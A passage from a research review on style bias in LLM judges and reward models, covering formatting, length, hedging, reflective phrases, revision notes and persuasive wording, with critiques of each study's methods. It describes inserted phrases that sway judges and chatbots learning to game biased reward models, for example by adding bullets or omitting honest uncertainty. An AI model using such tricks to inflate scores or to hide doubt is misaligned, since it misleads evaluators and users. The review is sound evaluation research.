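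There are other reasons for caution. The two people agreed with each other on 53% of the pairs, about what coin flips would produce. One of them had designed the experiment and could see which answer had the bullet points, even though the order was random. The models' percentages are also higher on these 30 pairs than in the full test of 100 comparisons, so the gap between models and people might shrink if people judged all 100. Llama's bias score, for example, is 0.70 on these pairs and 0.40 on the full test.

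*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test whose results suggest the opposite. The study used GPT-4o to make answers to 100 arena questions more structured, with the double-rewrite method described earlier to limit accidental changes. Three paid participants judged each pair by majority vote. Four reward models scored the structured version higher in 89.5% of pairs, and people preferred it about as often. When answers were padded instead, the reward models scored the longer one higher in 60.1% of pairs, but people preferred it in only 33.7%.

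This result is better supported than the 57%, but it probably overstates how much people care about layout in ordinary use. The researchers told participants to pay close attention to both content and formatting. Making an answer "more structured" can also mean putting its points in a better order, which changes the substance. The prompt printed in the appendix for removing structure is a copy of the one for removing flattery, so it's unclear how the researchers produced the plain versions.

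No participant in either check was asked which answer had better reasoning. The gap between 57% and roughly 90% may come mostly from differences in what participants thought they were supposed to judge.

### What people and model judges weigh differently

Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, compared the two kinds of judge on answers that nobody had rewritten. They took up to 5,000 single-message questions from Chatbot Arena, with the users' votes, and had six model judges compare the same answers. Their method assumes that people's votes reflect an underlying score for each pair of answers, and that a model judge's score is a distorted version of it:

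judge's score = β × people's score + γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + …

Each *x* is the difference between the two answers in one feature, such as length, and each γ measures how much more weight the model judge gives that feature than people do. A γ of zero means the judge and people give the feature equal weight, even if that weight is large.

All six model judges differed from people by a statistically significant amount in the weight they gave to three features. They gave more weight than people did to bold text (γ from 0.25 to 0.77), and less to length (−0.54 to −2.05) and to how creative and engaging the answer was (−0.32 to −1.27). GPT-4.1, the most capable of the six, was closest to people on all three. This fits the idea that better judges are closer to people, but one model is weak evidence.

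The negative γ for length means that the model judges gave length less weight than Arena voters did, not that they disliked it. This may be consistent with the other two studies, where several of Soumik's judges liked padding and the people in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study disliked it. Maia Polo and colleagues studied natural answers, where the longer one often has more content. Arena voters may reward that extra content more than model judges do, and still dislike an answer that somebody has deliberately padded.

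When the researchers looked at technical questions separately, none of the gaps was statistically significant. Soumik's judges had their strongest markdown preferences on technical material, so the two findings would be consistent if people also prefer formatted answers to technical questions. However, the technical sample was smaller, so the researchers could have missed a real gap. The study is also observational, so an apparent effect of bold text may be due to something else about the answers that contain it.

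### How the preference enters training

Reward models can pass on a preference for bullet points to the chatbots trained with them. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) traced this preference from the preference data to the finished model.

They first measured the preference by removing the formatting from answers that contained bold text or lists and asking a judge to compare the two versions, using 200 pairs for each kind of formatting. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the bold version 89.5% of the time and the list version 75.75%, counting a tie as half a win. On Soumik's scale, these are scores of 0.79 and about 0.52. Of six openly available models that score or rank answers, four preferred bold text more than 95% of the time. Their preference for lists varied much more, from no preference to choosing the list 93.5% of the time.

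One of their examples shows how this can affect a comparison of reasoning. The question is how long a shadow a 60-metre building casts when the sun is 22° above the horizon. Two answers use the same trigonometry to get 148.51 metres. GPT-4 preferred the second, which set out the equations more formally. After the researchers put parts of the first answer in bold, without changing the mathematics, GPT-4 preferred the first.

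Zhang and colleagues tested how much biased data it takes to create such a preference. They first trained reward models on a dataset without any examples of the relevant formatting. The model trained without lists showed almost no preference for them, choosing them 51% of the time. They then added pairs in which the preferred answer had a list and the rejected one was the same answer without it. When these pairs made up 0.14% of the data, the preference for lists rose to 71.5%, and at 0.7% it reached 77.5%. For bold text, 0.7% raised the preference from 57.5% to 88%.

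The next step was to train a chatbot with these reward models. The chatbot wrote five answers to each prompt, the reward model ranked them, and training made answers like the top-ranked one more likely and answers like the bottom-ranked one less likely. If two answers are about equally good and only one has bullet points, a biased reward model ranks that one higher. The chatbot then learns to use bullets, which are much easier to add than a better argument. Llama 3 8B already used a lot of bold text and lists, and training increased both, even with the reward model trained on the cleaned data. The increase was larger when the chatbot kept writing new answers for the reward model to score during training, because it could keep building on what had scored well.

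Real preference data shows a similar tilt towards structured answers. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from a dataset used to train many open reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one answer was structured, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. As with the arena votes, the structured answers may also have been better in substance, but a reward model can't separate the two effects and may learn to reward structure itself.

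*SteerRM* (2026) found features inside reward models that respond to formatting, including one that responds to the asterisks around bold text whatever the text is about. These features appear in the early layers, and the same set carried over well from one reward model to another.

Reward models are only one reason that chatbots write in markdown. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) points out that models also learn from enormous amounts of text from sites such as GitHub and Stack Exchange, where people already write in it. Training on preferences then strengthens the habit.

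Tests of reward models now include pairs in which the worse answer has the more elaborate style, which avoids the argument over whether the two should tie. RM-Bench, as *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes it, takes a right and a wrong answer and writes each in three styles: short, detailed plain text, and detailed markdown. In the hard cases the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, so a reward model that relies on length or markdown will choose it. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses 1,000 arena votes in which people rejected an answer that was at least 30% longer than its rival and had at least as much markdown.

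### Judges' scores and answer keys

If style influences a judge, a model's score from that judge might rise even if the model gets no better at tasks with known answers. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) looked for this effect in Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which a model judge compares each answer with one from an older version of GPT-4.

The paper first compares eight leading models' results on four benchmarks. LiveBench and HELM, which have answer keys, agreed closely (a correlation of 0.94). Arena-Hard-Auto agreed well with the public votes on Chatbot Arena (0.81) but less with LiveBench (0.51) and HELM (0.40). The abstract says that judges' preferences "do not correlate" with concrete measures, a stronger claim than these figures support. With only eight models, the correlation of 0.40 has a 95% interval from about −0.4 to 0.9.

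The training comparison by Feuer and colleagues is more informative. They assembled SOS-Bench, which combines 19 existing benchmarks with answer keys and covers world knowledge, instruction following and safety. They then used preference data to further train three versions of Llama 3 8B that had already learned to follow instructions.

| Starting model | Arena-Hard-Auto | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
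|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 4.3 → 12.4 | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 |
| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 |

The judge's score rose for all three models and more than doubled for two of them, while world knowledge fell slightly in all three. The changes in instruction following were within the margin of error. Safety clearly improved in the Magpie model, so the training improved more than the writing style. Still, anyone who saw only the judge's scores would have thought the models had become far more capable.

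Feuer and colleagues also asked judges to rate style, correctness, completeness, safety and conciseness separately before giving an overall verdict. Across models, the style ratings tracked the overall verdict almost perfectly (0.999), and the correctness ratings less closely (0.88). This doesn't prove that style drove the verdict, because a judge who likes an answer may rate everything about it highly, including its style.

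The researchers came closer to a causal test by altering the highest-scoring model's answers and having GPT-4o mini judge them again. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the model's score by 13%. The score fell by 63% when GPT-4o mini made the answers as short as possible, and by 96% when it rewrote them in a sarcastic tone, with instructions to keep the facts. These changes differ in size, since sarcasm affects every sentence and a wrong fact affects only one. The judge may also have missed many of the factual errors, which are harder to notice than sarcasm.

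## Wording that sounds reflective, revised or confident

Models often write phrases such as "wait" or "let me think" when they reason before answering. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a phrase can sway a judge when there is no reasoning behind it.

The idea came from their results on position bias. They gave judges pairs of answers in which one was already marked as better, and put that answer first in some trials and second in others. Two of the five judges were reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1 and R1-70b, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to reason in the same way. The others were GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3. On one dataset, DeepSeek-R1 chose the better answer 85% of the time when it came second and 60% when it came first. For DeepSeek-V3, the figures were 93% and 39%. GPT-4o chose the better answer less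 often when it came second (70%) than when it came first (84%).

Wang and colleagues suggest that training data explains the preference for the later answer. In training examples, the solution typically comes after lengthy working, so a judge may treat the first answer as working and the second as the conclusion. To test this, they inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two answers without changing either answer. The DeepSeek models then favoured the second answer more strongly. Wang and colleagues call this "superficial reflection bias".

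The result fits their hypothesis, but the experiment varied the prompt, not the training data. It also compared the phrase only with no phrase, so a neutral interruption might have had a similar effect. Or the phrase may make the second answer look like the same writer's correction of the first. A judge who reads it that way has misunderstood the task but has a sensible reason to trust the later answer.

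Because the phrase appeared between the answers, the experiment doesn't show that a reflective tone within an answer raises that answer's score.

### The same phrase with more judges

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, included the phrase in JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark that covers 12 biases. They began with pairs of answers, one of which people had preferred. For the reflection test, they put the preferred answer first and inserted the phrase before the other.

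For assertive wording, attractive formatting and cheerful wording, a Gemini model rewrote both answers, removing the feature from the better one and adding it to the worse one, so the style always favoured the worse answer. In one pair, the better reply to a request for "2 plus 2 but spooky" gives 4 in a spooky voice, and the worse one gives the answer as "undoubtedly" 666. A stronger Gemini model then compared the rewritten answers, and the researchers discarded any pair in which its choice no longer matched the original human preference.

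Their error measure, the bias sensitivity rate, counts how often a correct verdict becomes wrong:

rate = (verdicts that were right before the change and wrong after it) / (verdicts that were right before the change).

If a judge is right about 400 pairs and adding the phrase makes it wrong about 40 of them, the rate is 10%. The measure leaves out pairs that the judge got wrong before the phrase was added, since the phrase can't have caused those mistakes.

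| Judge | Reflective phrase | Assertive wording | Attractive formatting | Cheerful wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% | 5.9% | 22.1% | 5.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.4% | 11.6% | 17.6% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini | 8.5% | 10.3% | 13.7% | 8.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 8.7% | 9.0% | 12.2% | 3.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 13.5% | 35.3% | 41.1% | 22.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33.7% | 23.3% | 42.2% | 12.3% |

The first four judges had the lowest overall rates of the 11 that give written verdicts, but newer models have since replaced them. Formatting changed more of their verdicts than any of the three kinds of wording did. Two recent reward models had similar results, with rates of 6% to 7% for assertive wording and 20% to 22% for formatting. Zhou and colleagues did not run the reflection test on reward models, which score each answer separately.

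The reflective phrase doesn't affect only reasoning models, since the rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo is only slightly higher than for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But the test probably understates its effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo. That judge strongly favours whichever answer comes first, and the better answer always came first in this test, so the judge's preference worked against the phrase.

The rates also make the damage look larger than it is, because some verdicts changed from wrong to right. Across all 12 biases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right. Its overall rate is 10.2%, but its accuracy fell by only about two percentage points. DeepSeek-R1 changed 444 from right to wrong and 222 from wrong to right, and its accuracy fell by about five points. Some changes in both directions may be random. The filtering may also have produced some of the corrections.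 It kept rewritten pairs only if a strong model judged them correctly, which probably left easier pairs. Zhou and colleagues report these counts only for all the biases combined, so the reflective phrase's net effect on accuracy is unclear.

The formatting rates may partly reflect real improvements in the replies. In one pair, the user had written "I want to argue with you", and the rewrite that was supposed to add formatting to the worse reply turned it into a useful guide to debating. The filter removed that pair but missed others. Two PhD students examined 16 of the formatting pairs that passed and found that the originally better answer was still better in 14.

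### Reflection within the reasoning

A model's comments on its own work can indicate whether that work is correct. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) examined remarks such as "Looks good" and "but I am not sure" in the reasoning traces of three models. Steps that the model commented on positively were correct 78.1% of the time, compared with 66.2% for steps it was unsure about and 45.6% for steps it criticised. A judge who took these remarks into account would therefore be using real evidence, unless an experimenter had inserted them.

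Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, tested how judges respond to whole traces. Qwen3 8B, a small model, answered 500 factual questions and got only 23.2% right. Judges without an answer key then marked each answer correct or incorrect, first from the answer alone and then with the trace as well.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, without → with trace | Correct answers rejected, without → with trace |
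|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 11% → 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% |

When shown the traces, Qwen3 8B accepted nearly every answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted far fewer wrong answers but also rejected almost half of the correct ones. Its overall accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, largely because most of the answers were wrong, so rejecting more answers was likely to improve accuracy.

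A trace can help a careful judge by showing doubts that the answer leaves out. When asked when Toyota first came to the United States, Qwen3 8B answered 1958. In its trace, the model wrote that some sources might give 1957, the correct answer, but then dismissed the idea.

Traces from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, were more misleading, and every judge became more likely to accept its wrong answers after seeing its reasoning. Tu and colleagues also inserted true but irrelevant facts into traces, which made nearly all the judges more likely to reject the answer. This suggests that judges respond to how smoothly the reasoning reads, although irrelevant facts also make the reasoning itself worse.

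Natural traces combine a reflective tone with evidence, so comparing answers with and without them can't isolate the effect of tone. In some cases, though, judges have accepted answers that began as if reasoning would follow but contained none.

### Notes that say an answer was revised

A claim of careful revision can raise a score even when the answer hasn't changed. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, collected answers to 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks and had seven model judges score them from 1 to 10. They then made small changes to the answers, such as adding a note at the end, and had the judges score them again. These are the average scores from Llama 3.1 8B, the judge they studied most closely:

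| Version of the answer | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original | 5.84 |
| With a note that it was "carefully revised and professionally refined" | 6.61 |
| Reworded with neutral, scholarly terms | 6.01 |
| Reworded in an emotional, gloomy tone | 5.77 |
| With a note that most reviewers rated it highly | 5.38 |
| With a note that it was raw AI output no human had reviewed | 5.27 |

The note about revision added 0.77 points, far more than any other favourable change. A note about approval from reviewers lowered the score, so the judge didn't reward all praise. The gain from the revision note was smallest on school mathematics problems (0.41) and largest on a set of very hard science questions (1.15), which is consistent with a judge relying more on the note when it can't check the answer.

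Xu and colleagues list the scholarly rewording as positive "sentiment", but it wasn't cheerful. One answer said that moss and trees are "taxonomically associated" with a forest. The closest evidence on cheerful wording comes from JudgeBiasBench, where such wording changed between 3.0% and 8.3% of the strongest judges' correct verdicts. That rate isn't directly comparable to a change in score, so it isn't clear how much more the revision note affects judges than a cheerful tone does.

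The revision note probably raises scores less when the judge is a stronger model. Xu and colleagues found that five favourable changes, including the note, raised Llama 3.1 8B's scores by an average of 0.24 points but GPT-4.1's by only 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. Unfavourable changes still lowered the scores GPT-4.1 gave by an average of 0.36 points.

To find out whether people also respond to such notes, three graduate students compared 250 answers with and without a note saying whether the answer had been revised. They rated the two versions almost equal in overall quality, at 2.99 on a scale where 3 means equal. But the students saw both versions together and could tell that the answers were the same, while the model judges scored each version separately. People who saw only one version might give the note more weight.

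### What happens inside the judge

Xu and colleagues also looked for the cause in the judges' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Each layer produces a long list of these numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. When Llama 3.1 8B processed unaltered answers, the points for the end of the text formed a tight cluster. Most altered answers produced points well outside it, and different kinds of alteration moved the points in different directions.

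A consistent direction could be a side effect of reading the note and have no influence on the score. To test this, the researchers changed the activations directly at one layer:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*,

where *h* is the original list of numbers, *v* is the direction associated with one kind of alteration, and α sets the size and sign of the change. Adding the direction while the judge read an unaltered answer produced scores like those for altered answers. Subtracting it while the judge read an altered answer brought the score back close to its original level. Random changes of the same size had less than about a tenth of the effect.

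This is good evidence that the directions can control the score. The tests covered three unfavourable alterations, including the note about unreviewed AI output, so they don't directly explain the gain from the note about revision. The researchers also estimated the directions from the clearest cases, where the score had moved by at least two points. They say that the judge may normally reach its biased score in another way.

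The shifts lay mostly outside the main directions in which the answers' activations varied. Xu and colleagues take this to mean that the note doesn't simply make the answer register as generally worse. But the directions for different alterations overlap. Using the direction for the wrong alteration had less than half the effect of using the right one, and about three to four times the effect of using a random one.

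A judge can also detect an alteration without changing its score. A classifier that read the judge's activations scored 0.97 at telling altered answers from unaltered ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Predicting which alterations would lower the judge's score was harder. A simple predictor based on the directions scored 0.82 on three benchmarks it hadn't seen, compared with 0.63 for a language model that read only the text.

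### Correct answers that sound unsure

Many model judges mark down correct answers that express uncertainty. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested this on answers to factual questions. Each answer had a plain version, a hedged version with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", and an emphatic version with one such as "I am confident that". The judges had the correct answer, so they didn't need to use tone as a clue to whether a response was right.

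| Judge | Plain | Emphatic | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |

When language models judged correct answers written by GPT-4, hedging lowered GPT-4o's acceptance rate by 19 percentage points and halved Llama 3 8B's, but GPT-4 Turbo accepted slightly more of the hedged answers. Emphasis didn't lead any judge to accept more answers, and it made some slightly less accurate.

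Some of the hedges may have looked like refusals. One begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer", which a judge could reasonably read as declining to answer, even though an answer follows. Human judges seem to have told hedges from refusals. In a check of 100 answers, they agreed with the correct verdict 87.3% of the time for the plain versions and 87.0% for the hedged ones.

The penalty for hedging was smaller when GPT-4o compared two answers. It chose the correct answer 93.3% of the time when both were plain, and 88.3% when only the correct one was hedged. The same change lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 77.0% to 46.8%, so it chose the plain wrong answer more often than the hedged correct one.

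A judge without a reference answer has some reason to distrust hedged answers. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) examined how often models hedge without being asked to, and found that hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. But three-quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge, so a confident tone is poor evidence that an answer is right. Overall, the wording separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than guessing.

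The JudgeBiasBench test of assertive wording made the worse answer more assertive and the better one less so. Given these results, some verdicts may have changed mainly because the better answer's wording was weaker, rather than because the worse one used words like "undoubtedly".

Reward models also penalise hedging. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of answers to questions with known solutions. They argue that a reward model that can do the task should rank the four possible answers in this order:

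correct and direct ≥ correct and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and direct.

This ordering allows a small penalty for hedging a correct answer, as long as the answer still ranks above the wrong ones. But the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer was hedged. All five models also scored direct wrong answers higher than hedged ones, the reverse of the proposed order.

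The preference may come from the human choices that reward models learn from. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a survey of how models express doubt, describes earlier research in which reward models scored plain statements above emphatic ones and gave hedged statements negative scores. The survey suggests that the people who supplied the preference data disliked uncertainty. This is compatible with the finding that human judges treated hedged answers fairly, because those judges were checking answers against a reference, not choosing the one they liked better. As with bullet points, a chatbot trained with such a reward model can learn the preference and leave out "I'm not sure" even when its answer is wrong.

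## Structured and eloquent arguments scored for logic and by experts

Unlike a note claiming that an answer was revised, a sentence that states one of an argument's hidden assumptions may add to the argument, because the reader can then check whether the assumption is true. *Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, compared how model judges and human experts responded to analyses that stated their assumptions explicitly.

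The researchers had a language model analyse 758 documents on machine learning, hand surgery and defence policy. It wrote some analyses from a single prompt and others from structured prompts that told it to look for unstated assumptions and omissions, infer patterns and raise objections.

Three model judges all favoured the structured analyses, Claude Opus 4.6 by margins of 15.6% to 32.0%, GPT-5.2 by 9.4% to 25.3% and GLM-5 by 7.6% to 26.9%. The researchers then removed the scoring criteria and had judges from two model families choose between the analyses. The judges picked the structured one 96.2% of the time.

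Four experts compared the analyses without knowing which was which, and they disagreed. Two preferred the single-prompt version because it was more concrete and more careful with facts. One preferred the structured version for the depth of its inferences, and one saw no meaningful difference. Model judges had scored the structured analyses highest for making assumptions explicit, but the two experts who preferred the single-prompt version thought these assumptions were obvious to anyone in the field.

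The researchers attribute the split to specialists already knowing most of what their literature leaves unstated. For example, an analysis might point out that studies of a tendon repair assume patients will do their exercises afterwards. A model judge could count that as an insight, but a hand surgeon would already know it.

Four people are too few to show what experts in general prefer. If one expert in four favours the structured version, the 95% interval for the share of all experts who would do so is about 1% to 81%. With four experts across three fields, at least one field had no more than one expert. The 96.2% also isn't directly comparable with the experts' split, because it is a share of comparisons rather than of people. The split shows that some specialists can dislike analyses that model judges choose almost every time.

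The two kinds of analysis also differed in content, since the structured prompts produced assumptions and objections that the single prompt may not have. The judges could therefore have been responding to substance. The 96.2% result shows that their preference doesn't depend on the scoring criteria. The researchers call this an intrinsic bias, but the judges might also prefer the structured analyses under different criteria because those analyses are better.

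*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) found a similar gap with stories. A panel of model judges preferred a reasoning model's stories 98.3% of the time, while people preferred them 58.0%. The stories differed in content as well as style, and three of the panel's five judges used the same underlying model.

### Whether structure deserves credit

There is a good case for the model judges' preference, because an argument that states its assumptions is easier to check. In the speed-limit example, the claim that the lower limit worked depends on the assumption that nothing else made the road safer. A traffic engineer might find that too obvious to mention, but a town councillor who read it would know to ask about the neighbouring roads.

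On this view, the experts' complaint about obvious assumptions is mainly about usefulness. They wanted to learn something new, but a premise can support a conclusion even if the reader already knew it. Their complaint about factual discipline is harder to answer this way, because stating the assumptions behind an analysis doesn't justify a conclusion that goes beyond what its documents support.

The case for giving credit for structure is strongest when the structure adds something to check, such as an assumption or an objection with a reply. It is weaker when two answers make the same argument and one only adds headings and bullet points, as in Soumik's pairs of markdown and prose answers.

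The effect of stating assumptions also depends on whether the judge checks them. A judge who checks a stated assumption and finds it false should mark the argument down, even though stating it made the error easier to find. A judge who rewards openness without checking will give false assumptions the same credit as true ones. Models can also list assumptions with very little effort, so a list is weak evidence of careful thought.

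Preferences alone can't settle this, because they don't show whether the structure helped anyone find a mistake. An experimenter could plant the same error in a structured and an unstructured version of one analysis, then count how many readers find it in each. If more readers found it in the structured version, judges could credit structure with making errors easier to find. If fewer did, perhaps because the tidy layout made them trust the analysis, judges would have reason to be wary of structure.

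### The same scientific idea with grander claims

Ideas for scientific research are hard to score because nobody knows yet whether they will work. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether writing style affects the score a model judge gives an idea. To build their benchmark, SciStyleBench, they took the ideas from 600 papers at two machine-learning conferences, on subjects including biology and economics, and had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite them.

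Each idea has 15 versions, but only nine are supposed to keep its substance. They are the original, a paraphrase, a plain version without rhetoric, and six versions with an added style:

- more words;
- a grand vision;
- more confidence;
- more emphasis on novelty;
- more emphasis on practical uses;
- a combination of vision, novelty and practical uses, which the researchers call "Ultimate Hype".

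The other six versions change the substance on purpose. One removes the support for the idea, one introduces a logical flaw and one adds useful information. Each of the last three combines one of these changes with a persuasive or wordy style.

Model judges scored the versions on novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity. To measure the effect of style, Ji and colleagues defined a Style Bias Index:

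index = average of |(styled score − plain score) − (paraphrase score − plain score)|.

The plain score cancels out, so the index is the average size of the gap between the styled version's score and the paraphrase's score.

For four general-purpose judges, the average gap was 0.566 points. The gap was largest for clarity (1.185 points) and feasibility (0.702). It is reasonable for clarity scores to change with the wording, because clarity is partly a matter of presentation. The change in feasibility is harder to justify, since a scientist would have to do the same work under either description. If the overall figure is a simple average of the five qualities, the gaps for novelty, significance and rigour averaged about 0.31 points.

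The index measures how much scores changed but not which styles raised them, because it counts a one-point gain the same as a one-point loss. For example, if a judge gives one idea 7 in the confident version and 6 in the paraphrase, then gives the next idea 6 and 7, the index is 1 even though confidence had no overall effect. The index also includes random variation, so some of the 0.566 may have nothing to do with style.

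Two other measures are more informative about direction. One is how often a judge gave a higher score to the version with better substance, such as the plain version over the one with a logical flaw. The other is how often it scored a strong idea in plain words above a weak idea in a persuasive style. These are the results when the judges saw only the idea:

| Judge | Style Bias Index | Scored better substance higher | Scored strong plain idea above weak persuasive one |
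|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.780 | 86% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.487 | 76% | 75% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.308 | 51% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.354 | 2% | 1% |

Both percentages count ties as failures, so guessing would not necessarily score 50%, and a judge that gave every idea the same score would get 0%. Each percentage appears to come from 100 pairs, because the published "standard errors" equal the variance for a sample of that size. If so, the margin of error is up to about 10 percentage points.

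Qwen3.5 4B had a high index but was the best of the four models at recognising substance. Its scores changed with style, but they changed more reliably with the quality of the idea. The larger Qwen model's scores were steadier, but it was worse at telling good ideas from bad ones. Giving many ideas the same score could produce both results.

Ji and colleagues found an extreme case of this in OpenReviewer, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to review papers. When it also received background literature from the idea's field, its index fell to a nearly perfect 0.078, but it never scored the better version higher. They conclude that a low index is a good sign only in a judge that can also recognise substance.

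The same problem affects the results for judges that saw literature on the specific idea. When the four general-purpose judges saw the titles and abstracts of the 50 most relevant papers, their average index fell from 0.73 to 0.32. But the share of pairs in which they scored better substance higher also fell, from 54% to 44%. The extra evidence seems to have made their scores more uniform without improving their ability to identify better substance.

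The paper's title, *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, suggests a more general failure than these figures show. Averaged over all the tests with and without literature, the four judges scored the strong but plain idea above the weak but persuasive one in 55.4% of pairs. Llama 3.1 8B, the oldest judge, accounts for much of the low average. The other three averaged 70%, so they usually scored the stronger idea higher, though they still made many mistakes.

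Even small changes in score can matter when a laboratory uses a judge to choose which ideas to pursue. Ji and colleagues ranked all 600 ideas in each style and compared each ranking with that of the plain versions. On average, 4.6% of the top five ideas changed, as did 15.9% of the top thirty, or about five ideas. Some of these changes might have happened anyway if the judges had scored the plain versions a second time.

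The rewrites also sometimes changed the substance. Two people compared 320 pairs of originals and rewrites, and found that 93.1% of the rewrites kept the scientific substance and 90.9% seemed as good as the originals. The "Ultimate Hype" rewrites did worse, at 35 of 40 and 33 of 40. A judge may have been right to change its score when a rewrite changed the substance or didn't seem as good.

### Debates ranked by readers and by formal rules

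Political arguments can't be scored against known correct answers, and experts may disagree about them as much as anyone else. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) instead compares readers' opinions with the outcome of debates under formal rules.

Thirteen computer science students and nine model configurations took part in 192 debates about government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare. The models were GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium, which newer models have since replaced. Each model debated alone, as a team of agents that divided the work of writing a reply, and as a team that could also look up arguments in a database.

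For the readers' ranking, the researchers paired four-turn excerpts from different debates, always comparing speakers on the same side of politics. Seven people judged each of the 1,386 pairs and chose the speaker with the more persuasive arguments, or called it a tie. The nine model configurations took the top nine places.

The logical ranking uses rules based on a formal system that Prakken published in 2006. The rules allow a speaker to make a claim, ask why, give a reason, ask a question, concede or retract. A language model labels each sentence as one of these moves, and the system records what each speaker has committed to. A speaker loses by conceding the opponent's opening claim or retracting their own. If neither happens within 40 turns, or within 30 minutes when a person takes part, the debate is a draw and each side gets half a win.

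The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model, the same kind that arenas use, to each set of results. These are the models' places among the 22 debaters:

| Model configuration | Readers' ranking | Logical ranking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, team with database | 1 | 13 |
| Grok 3, team with database | 2 | 14 |
| GPT-4o, alone | 3 | 4 |
| Grok 3, team | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-4o, team | 5 | 11 |
| Mistral Medium, team with database | 6 | 5 |
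| Mistral Medium, team | 7 | 8 |
| Mistral Medium, alone | 8 | 2 |
| Grok 3, alone | 9 | 12 |

A student whom readers ranked 15th came first in the logical ranking, and the student they ranked last came 10th. People took five of the top ten places in the published logical ranking, although the paper's text gives the number as six.

Robinson and colleagues describe a systematic gap between rhetorical fluency and argumentative strength, but the models still ranked higher than the students on average. The models' mean rank was 5th with readers and 8th on logic, while the students' was 16th with readers and about 14th on logic. Students held all of the bottom eight places in the logical ranking.

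The models were also likely to fall somewhat regardless of how good their logic was. Debaters who hold the top nine places in one ranking can't rise as a group in another, and random variation will tend to push some of them down. The two rankings ordered 88 of the 231 possible pairs of debaters differently, compared with about 115 expected for unrelated rankings. This weak agreement could be due to chance, since there were only 22 debaters.

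GPT-4o and Grok 3, working in teams with a database, fell the furthest. The researchers suggest that these additions made the models more fluent and gave them more evidence to cite without improving their inferences. Mistral Medium does not fit this explanation well, because with the same additions it came 6th with readers and 5th on logic.

### What the logical ranking measures

A speaker's logical rating is a poor measure of reasoning quality because it depends on who gives way. Suppose one speaker claims that the lower speed limit made the main road safer, and the other replies that accidents fell just as much on the neighbouring roads. The first speaker loses if they accept this objection and withdraw the claim, but gets a draw if they ignore it and keep talking until time runs out.

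A false or irrelevant reason also doesn't lead to defeat unless the speaker ends up conceding or retracting. The rules have some bearing on logic, because the record of commitments can help an opponent expose a contradiction, but they can't make the speaker respond to it honestly.

The models also decided for themselves whether they had conceded or retracted. Robinson and colleagues did this because people in a debate recognise their own defeats, but they acknowledge that some models may give in too easily and others not easily enough. A model trained to be agreeable could lose even with the better argument. The researchers suggest comparing the results with a neutral judge's.

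The match-ups make the ratings even less certain. People took part in only 48 of the 192 debates, and Mistral Medium working alone, which ranked second for logic, never debated a person. The readers also saw only four turns at a time, while the logical result came from the whole debate, so a speaker could argue well in the excerpt and concede later.

The readers' ranking is good evidence that these models' arguments were more persuasive than the students'. The logical ranking is much weaker evidence that the models' arguments were unsound, and the experiment did not vary eloquence separately from content. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) suggests that rhetoric can sway people who judge debates between models. It found that 369 people's verdicts shifted by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used devices such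 as jargon, extra length and fallacies.

### When experts disagree about research proposals

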